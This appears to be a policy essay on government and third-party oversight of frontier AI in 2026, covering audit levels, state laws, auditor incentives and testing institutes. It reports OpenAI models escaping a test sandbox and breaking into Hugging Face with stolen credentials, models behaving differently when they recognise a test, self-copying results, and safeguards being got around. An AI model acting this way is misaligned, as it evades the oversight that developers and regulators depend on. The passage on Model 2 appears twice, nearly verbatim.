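| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some filters switched off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities and some honest mistakes in one system | Yes |
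| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Some of the models' internal workings, test logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Whether the company ran its tests as it described | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | The full internal workings of every model, and any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | No |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Whether the company is seriously deceiving the auditors | No |

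They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, fairly soon, the second for the leading ones. Auditors at both levels can catch mistakes but will probably miss fraud, so the audits feasible now still depend partly on the company's honesty.

An accurate audit of one model can also be misleading about the company. Auditors could correctly find that Anthropic's public models had good safeguards while knowing nothing about Model 2, the stronger system its staff were using internally. A company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to withdraw their conclusions when important conditions change.

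At the second level, auditors would also learn how careful the company has been, because they would read complete safety cases and interview the people who wrote them. Before September 2026, such an auditor could have questioned OpenAI's assumption that a model in training had no route to the live internet.

### What had become law by late 2026

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year, publish a redacted report and send it to the state. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is very little for OpenAI or Anthropic.

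The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mostly means writing a safety framework and following it. The company chooses the danger thresholds in that framework, so an auditor could honestly approve a company that follows its own lax rules. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, government would set the required outcome instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but lets the company require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict the notes they take.

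California's law is weaker still, although its sponsor first proposed something closer to Ball's proposal. Under an early version, if someone sued a certified developer, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. A later version would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. On August 24, legislators removed the commission and the state standards, and BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change.

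Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", but no company has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not settle the case. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

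Other governments have done less. New York's law and California's earlier one on frontier AI require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations, and Connecticut's legislature then passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the idea, and Ball was a fellow there.

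Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act in Congress, the federal government would have licensed the auditors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). OpenAI supports its successor, the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

OpenAI, legislators in both parties and the president support outside auditing, and the president's September accord with AI companies includes it, so some form of it is likely to spread. It lets governments act without hiring hundreds of engineers and lets companies keep control of their releases. But neither Illinois nor California sets the safety outcome or chooses a company's auditor, so their new laws leave companies with much of the control they have under self-regulation.

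### When the company pays the auditor

An auditor who reports a serious flaw may lose the client. If a contract is worth $6 million in future profit and a bad report has a 50 percent chance of ending it, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If the auditor would lose $10 million after being caught hiding the flaw, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 30 percent. An auditor with a conscience may be honest anyway, but companies can choose more lenient auditors.

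Illinois and California both forbid companies from tying an auditor's pay to the result. Neither law stops a company from hiring a different auditor the following year, so the auditor in this example still stands to lose the $3 million. In the earlier model, a government can gain from an auditor whose bias lies between its own and the company's. That gain disappears if the fear of losing work gives the auditor the same bias as the company.

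### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

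By the 2000s, a few investment banks were bringing the rating agencies much profitable work rating securities built from thousands of home loans. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies' models had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so favouritism was not the only cause of the mistaken ratings.

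Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission began to supervise them only in 2007, under a law that barred it from regulating their methods. Financial rules also required or encouraged many investors to hold highly rated securities, so good ratings were in demand whether or not they were accurate. Compulsory AI audits could similarly create a market for certificates that satisfy the law but reveal very little.

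### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees stayed on the company's payroll, so they were even less independent than an outside auditor. Still, major American airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, so the arrangement had not obviously made flying dangerous by then.

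Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

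A congressional investigation later found that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees with delegated FAA duties reported feeling undue pressure. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 staff to oversee about 1,500 such employees. Hadfield and Clark blame badly underfunded oversight, while Brundage and colleagues stress the conflict of interest in letting a company certify its own work. Both explanations fit. The case also shows that having experts is not enough, since the FAA employed engineers and pilots who could have understood the danger of MCAS, but some of those who needed to know about the change never heard of it.

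### The Gujarat trial

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In Gujarat, India, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid their own auditors.

With the regulator's help, the economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, the trial changed several things:

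- The organisers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The reforms made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

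Emissions in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear because the regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

The trial combined several changes, so it can't show exactly how much each one contributed. In the numerical example above, random assignment and central payment would remove the $3 million an auditor loses by being honest, while the repeat measurements would raise the chance that a dishonest auditor is caught. The results are strong evidence that private auditors don't inevitably please the companies they check, and equally strong evidence that the arrangement in Illinois and California, where the company chooses and pays the auditor,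 can fail badly.

Copying the reforms for AI would be harder. Two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they use different tests or have different skills, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Random assignment would also be awkward with only a handful of developers and auditors, especially if each auditor needs months to learn how a company works. Central payment looks easier to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit AI evaluators and provide independent funding.

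### What the state would still have to know

A small government staff could do a lot to keep auditors honest by repeating a few of their tests. Suppose an auditor runs 40 tests on a developer's models and falsifies the results of five. If government engineers repeat four tests chosen at random, they have a 43 percent chance of picking at least one of the falsified ones. This is above the 30 percent at which honesty became the better choice in the earlier example, even though the government repeated only a tenth of the tests.

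But those engineers would have to be as skilled as the auditor, and they would need access to the same model version and settings. Third-party oversight therefore reduces the number of experts a government needs more than the level of skill they need. Officials would also have to decide which outcomes to require and recognise when a licensed auditor's methods had become outdated. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical expertise of their own and steady funding for oversight.

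The state also needs to know what to do with a bad report. Factories in Gujarat took accurate audits seriously because the regulator could shut them down. Illinois relies mainly on fines and will receive only redacted reports, so its officials may learn that a company has a problem but not enough to judge how serious it is.

### Whether evaluators are ready

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access to models that ordinary customers have. A few had earlier or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts that the developer could shape. Developers could also influence when an evaluation took place, what it covered and whether the results became public. The best work had nevertheless reached the first level of assurance. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its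 models might commit sabotage.

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that safety claims still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they had selected. Part of the difficulty is that evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for funding. METR has relied on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Not charging developers protects METR from some of the pressure a paid auditor faces, though a developer could still deny it access to the next model.

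Finding enough staff may be easier, at least for moderate assurance. If such an audit took 15 specialists six months, auditing five developers once a year would require about 38 full-time. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has more than twice that many technical staff. Auditing every major release or providing continuous oversight would take many more, and auditors would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. METR's founder came from OpenAI, so the cultural capture that Kwak describes could affect AI auditors even if no developer pays them.

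Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to automate much of their work with AI, which could make up for a shortage of people. The auditors would then need AI systems that could examine the most advanced models, and they might have to get those systems from the few companies they were auditing.

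## Can governments learn fast enough?

A government that relies on private auditors still needs officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one, and a government that writes its own rules needs to know even more. Informed public regulation is therefore likely only if officials can learn about frontier models roughly as fast as the models change.

### The optimists' case

Optimists point out that a regulator can know much less than the companies it oversees and still do its job. An inspector who couldn't design a jet engine can still read its test records and notice that nobody ran it in heavy rain. Few companies build frontier models, so officials might have to follow only a dozen systems at once. Testing is also cheap by the industry's standards. Britain's AI Security Institute costs about $80 million a year, while a single leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop.

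Governments have also built up expertise in a new technology before. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the railways, which changed too quickly for judges and legislatures to set fair rates. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose experts used statistics and the telegraph to keep up.

A government that knows little can also require companies to supply the knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check it. California's first frontier AI law, SB 53, follows this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the dilemma legislators face: acting early may lock in a bad policy, while acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed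 to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, so officials should know more in the second year than in the first, and the legislature can then tighten the rules with better information.

### The British and American testing bodies

Britain's institute is good evidence that a government can learn quickly. It opened in November 2023, and if the peer's account in the House of Lords is right, it could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards by June 2026. Its tests cover the dangers that worry security officials most. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites the institute's findings that frontier models can complete hacking tasks that require a professional with over ten years' experience, and can copy themselves in more than 60 percent of benchmark tasks. The institute also found that they are unlikely to be able to copy themselves in the real world yet. It gives away Inspect,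 the software it uses to run tests, so other governments don't have to build their own.

Its legal position is much weaker. Ministers created the institute without a law, and within 15 months they had renamed it and narrowed its remit towards national security, leaving out bias and discrimination. Companies still take part voluntarily, and if one refuses access before a launch, nobody has to tell Parliament. Rost rates the institute "adequate" on accountability but "failing" on the power to correct or halt a system.

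The lack of legal power matters less for models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. Optimists can also argue that Britain already has a skilled team, which takes longer to build than the one session in which Parliament could grant new powers.

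The American testing centre has become weaker. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend about three times the centre's budget on federal lobbying. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

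Two directors of the centre left in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, has filled in since. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

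It is less clear how much the centre has stopped publishing. ABC News reports that it no longer publishes its research. In his letter, Khanna complains mainly about one topic, whether Chinese models spread propaganda and censor their answers, though he also mentions press reports of blocked assessments. The centre was still publishing some results in July, when it released the Kimi K3 findings. If it now keeps its results private, federal agencies can still use them, but state officials and outside researchers can't learn from them or point out mistakes.

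According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, the White House planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials onto its own staff. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

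Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings that the technology industry dislikes. Defenders think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The June talks over Fable 5 lend some support to the defenders, because they involved many agencies and had no standing team to run them. But the talks also show why critics want to protect the testers' independence. By Anthropic's account, the centre's testers praised the original safeguards on a model that the administration had just forced offline. Testers who work for the White House might find it harder to contradict the administration in this way.

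Even a larger and more independent centre would have a mixed mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government. The centre tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements, but it is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

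### What California and New York require

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Duty of a large developer | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report before releasing a new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months |
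| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an incident that puts lives in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Register with the state | No | Yes, every two years |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Some safety staff | No |

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, but it did not cover a break-in by OpenAI's models that July. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report this to the state because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause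 catastrophic harm, and excludes safety tests of this kind.

Legislators had narrowed the law themselves. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. But a regulator would want to study an escape that hurts nobody, because it reveals a weakness before it harms anyone. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

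The reports that companies must file go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which has set up a confidential channel for them. An incident report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the reports on internal use. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also makes it hard for the office to ask outside experts whether a summary makes sense. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

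SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so outsiders can compare a release with the company's own promises and do some of the checking for the state. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

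Officials can't act on much of what they learn, though. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general write further rules, but the final version only lets the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. If the reports show that a definition is out of date, legislators must pass another bill to fix it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably manage this, but Congress would be much slower.

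California has since tried to learn from the summer's incidents. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to work on AI safety and brought in outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations they helped produce in November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent tests during training as well as before release, and collect reports on more kinds of incident. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

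California made these recommendations about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for a government and fits the optimists' prediction well. But they are still only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Legislators had also already proposed part of what the state learned in 2026, the mandatory shutdown capability, in a 2024 bill. Newsom vetoed that bill, and legislators then dropped the provision from SB 53.

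### Systems that regulators have never heard of

Regulators cannot ask about an internal system unless they know it exists. Kwon and Casper found this problem in a federal bill, and the state laws have it too. In July 2026, for example, an official would not have known to ask Anthropic about Model 2, which the company first described publicly in August, unless the latest quarterly summary had mentioned it. New York's register would have helped only a little, because it lists companies, not their systems.

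Anthropic did not describe Model 2 publicly until August 2026. In July, a government official would not have known to ask about it unless it had appeared in the latest quarterly summary. New York's register would have helped only a little, because it lists companies but not the systems they run.

The quarterly reports also leave companies a lot of discretion. Both laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Fifty engineers might try a model in March, 200 might use it in April, and by June it might be writing most of the company's code, with no single day on which extensive use began. The company also decides which changes are big enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools in February, treating each change as too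 small to report.

Medical regulators have found one way to deal with products that keep changing. Rost describes a scheme in which the maker of an AI medical device tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance how it expects to modify the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new review, but any other change needs one. An AI company could similarly get approval to retrain an internal model on the company's code, but not to let the model launch training runs. This would be harder for frontier AI, because a small change to a model may have effects that its developer did not expect, whereas a device maker can usually predict what an update will do. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but none that used generative AI.

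### Is AI progress speeding up?

Whether officials can keep up depends less on how fast AI is advancing than on whether it is accelerating. Suppose companies produce 12 units of new knowledge a year, and at the end of each year an agency learns half of what it doesn't yet know. If the agency starts level with the companies, it is 6 units behind after one year, 9 after two and 10.5 after three. The gap levels off and never exceeds 12 units, so a government can plan around it.

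Now suppose that the companies' output doubles every year, from 12 units to 24, 48 and 96. The same agency is 6 units behind after the first year, 15 after the second, 31.5 after the third and almost 64 after the fourth. To stay only 6 behind, it would have to learn 80 percent of what it doesn't know in the second year and 94 percent in the fourth, which would take more than hiring a few more people each year.

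The main reason to expect acceleration is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In an October securities filing reported by Infobae, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

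These figures show a large change in how Anthropic works, but not necessarily in how fast its models improve. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code does not make 45 times as many discoveries. The 26 percent figure is also based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. AI wrote most of its production code too, but the company said its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and investment. However, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its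 successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

There is some evidence of acceleration at OpenAI. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used the company's data on how well its base models predict OpenAI code they have not seen. METR calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This is one measure at one company, and better prediction does not necessarily mean more dangerous abilities, but the result fits the doubling example better than the steady one.

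Even METR's calculation relies on a company's data, so governments still depend on the industry to learn how quickly they are falling behind. The California recommendations would require more transparency about automated research, which could give officials their own figures.

### When disclosure is not enough

A government might get every document it asked for and still not understand the model. Rost distinguishes secrecy, which disclosure can fix, from problems that it can't. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access. A frontier model, by contrast, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and access to its weights and training records does not solve that problem. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported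 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Rost compares AI testing with nuclear inspection. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without being cleverer than the people who run the plant. A test of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but no test can prove that the ability is absent. If models become much more capable than the people testing them, failing to find a dangerous ability will be weaker and weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

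This argument is probably stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. Two of the year's most serious failures at OpenAI involved a flaw in a service that fetches software and a gap in how internet address lookups were filtered. A competent engineer with access to OpenAI's systems could have understood either one, but officials missed them because they were not there to look. Rost acknowledges that six cases, all rated by one person, can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

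A more hopeful reply is that agencies can use AI themselves. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo thinks AI could make government more capable and easier to oversee. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 public comments. AI could sort such comments, and a court or congressional committee could use it to find the assumptions behind the agency's decision.

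An AI regulator could do something similar with a developer's test records. It might have a model read millions of lines overnight and list every test for dangerous abilities that staff had stopped early or run on a weak version of the system. This would also help when companies swamp an agency with technical material, a problem Wendy Wagner identified, although companies can use AI to produce more of it.

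Like private auditors, the regulator might depend on the companies it oversees for these tools, and it might have to examine a stronger internal model using only the public version. Officials could test a tool by planting known errors in a set of records and counting how many it finds, but they would need skilled staff to plant realistic errors and judge the answers. Caputo notes that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI, so fewer people will be available to run such tests.

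### How Congress lost its technology experts

The United States has built technical capacity before and then dismantled it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1983 the office found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

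After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election, they wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. The office had cost about $22 million a year, more than twice what CAISI gets now, even before adjusting for inflation. The law that created the office is still in force, but it has no staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 but set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019.

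Some of the criticism was fair. A typical study took more than a year, so some reports arrived after Congress had voted. An AI regulator that worked at that pace would be describing models that companies had already replaced. But the office's specialists knew the subjects and the people in Congress who needed the advice, and Congress could not recover that knowledge simply by restoring the funding.

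The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office stayed neutral because it served many committees, run by both parties, and could not risk offending any of them. An expert body that serves a single leader has more reason to say what that leader wants to hear. If Bimber is right, the critics of CAISSI's move to the White House have the better argument, whatever the intentions of the people involved. Neutrality did not save the office, which had few enemies but also few supporters willing to fight for its budget.

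A new federal agency would have less protection from the president than older ones had. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't shield the heads of such agencies from removal by the president, ending a 90-year-old rule. Congress could instead put a testing body in the legislative branch, where it put the Office of Technology Assessment. That body could test models and publish the results, but it couldn't block a release, because the court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law.

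Other proposals would use existing institutions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have advanced models evaluated by the Energy Department, whose staff already run the nuclear weapons laboratories and are used to secret technical work. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, may instead let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. A state agency would be free of presidential control, but federal legislation could still override its powers.

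### What measurements would settle the question

Budgets and staff numbers show how hard a government is trying, not whether it is catching up. Several other measurements would be more informative.

| Measurement | How to take it | What optimists should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Compare the dates on which the company and officials first had evidence of a danger | It shrinks with each generation of models |
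| Independent discoveries | Count the serious flaws that officials found before anyone told them | Their share rises |
| Unreported systems | Check a company's computing records against its reports to the state | Inspectors find very few |
| Forecasts | Have officials and developers predict incidents before each release | Officials do about as well as developers |
| Staff turnover | Follow a testing team through two generations of models | Most of the team stays |

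The record so far is mixed. In June, Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, which government officials had helped to test. The British institute may have found other ways around them before the launch. Nobody has published enough of these cases to show a trend, and CAISSI's silence makes it harder to start looking for one.

Forecasts would show whether officials understand what companies tell them. Suppose that before each of 20 releases, a company and officials both estimate the chance that outsiders will defeat the safeguards within a month. The company always estimates 5 percent, and the officials 20 percent. If outsiders succeed on four of the releases, the officials' average squared error is 0.16 and the company's is 0.18, so the officials did slightly better. Twenty forecasts are too few to rule out luck, but a testing body that covered every major developer could collect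 many more within a few years.

Unreported systems are the hardest to count, but inspectors could look for them by choosing ten of a company's large computing jobs at random and checking whether each one was for a model the company had reported. If a fifth of all the company's large jobs involved unreported models, the inspectors would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one.

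## Is the obstacle knowledge or political will?

Explanations of weak AI governance tend to begin with governments' ignorance of the technology. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, puts much deeper technical expertise first on its list of what governments need. If ignorance is the main obstacle, governments that understand frontier AI better should also govern it more firmly. But a government held back mainly by money, rivalry or fear of losing access to the technology could hire many engineers and still leave the companies alone. Even if its inspectors found every unreported model, very little would change unless it wanted to act on the findings.

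*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and the project's supporters include Amazon and Microsoft. The paper treats willingness and ability as a single quality, because a state that lacks either has no real control over AI. Finding the obstacle requires separating them. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1, and a government's actual control equals the lower score. A government with ability of 0.8 and will of 0.3 has control of 0.3. More experts would not increase its control, but more will would, up to 0.8. If the scores were reversed, only more ability would help. The obstacle can therefore differ between countries, and a government that overcomes one may then be limited by the other.

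### Four governments in late 2026

| | Technical capacity | Legal authority | Binding duties on frontier developers | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small federal testing centre, plus experts in security agencies | No general federal power to stop a release; export and consumer law | None from Congress; state laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and, from 2028, audits | 18-day export order against Anthropic; federal demands for documents |
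| United Kingdom | Strong testing institute | No specific power over frontier models | None specific to them | None under an AI law; companies volunteer for tests |
| European Union | More than 140 staff in the AI Office, over 40 of them in its safety unit | Can demand documents and access, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Information requests; no fines; formal investigations reportedly close |
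| China | State laboratories and standards bodies, hard to judge from outside | Very broad, including approval before public release | Security assessment, registration and content rules for public services | Registration decisions; removal of non-compliant products |

If knowledge were the main obstacle, Britain should have some of the firmest rules. It has the weakest legal position of the four.

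### Britain

On November 29 the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a point where it improves itself without human direction.

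Burnham responded with a plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four principles it would rest on: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers, and AI serves the public good. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent but did not propose requiring them to be. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier models.

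Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree the compact at their November 2027 summit, and he indicated that common principles should come before a British AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for such a law, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. By putting the compact first, Britain lets either country delay its own AI law.

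In its 2024 election manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models. Since then the institute has learned a great deal, but the promised law has become a more distant prospect, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were the obstacle. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, and the government's reply in November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. A financial regulator, for example, can inspect how a bank uses a chatbot but is in no position to check a model still in training in California.

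Ministers have given several reasons for waiting to legislate. In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who copies material without a licence risks a civil lawsuit from its owner, which is not the same as a ban on training. Copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model abroad and selling it to British customers.

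On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more revealing reason for rejecting a law. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports him saying that a law could be counterproductive if it led to Britain losing access to frontier models, and that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". He was describing Britain's dependence on those models, which more testing would not reduce.

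The seriousness of the threat depends on the law. If a developer makes £400 million a year in profit from British customers and a reporting rule costs it £20 million, it will stay. If Britain required it to slow its training worldwide, leaving could easily be cheaper than complying. Reynolds was answering calls for a law to slow frontier AI, and his argument is much weaker against a law that only gave the institute a right to test models before release.

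One version of the ignorance explanation still fits Britain. If, as the institute wrote, nobody knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, ministers cannot simply write a safety standard into law. But they could make companies report incidents or hand over models for testing without solving that problem first.

### The European Union

The EU legislated first and built its expertise afterwards. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year.

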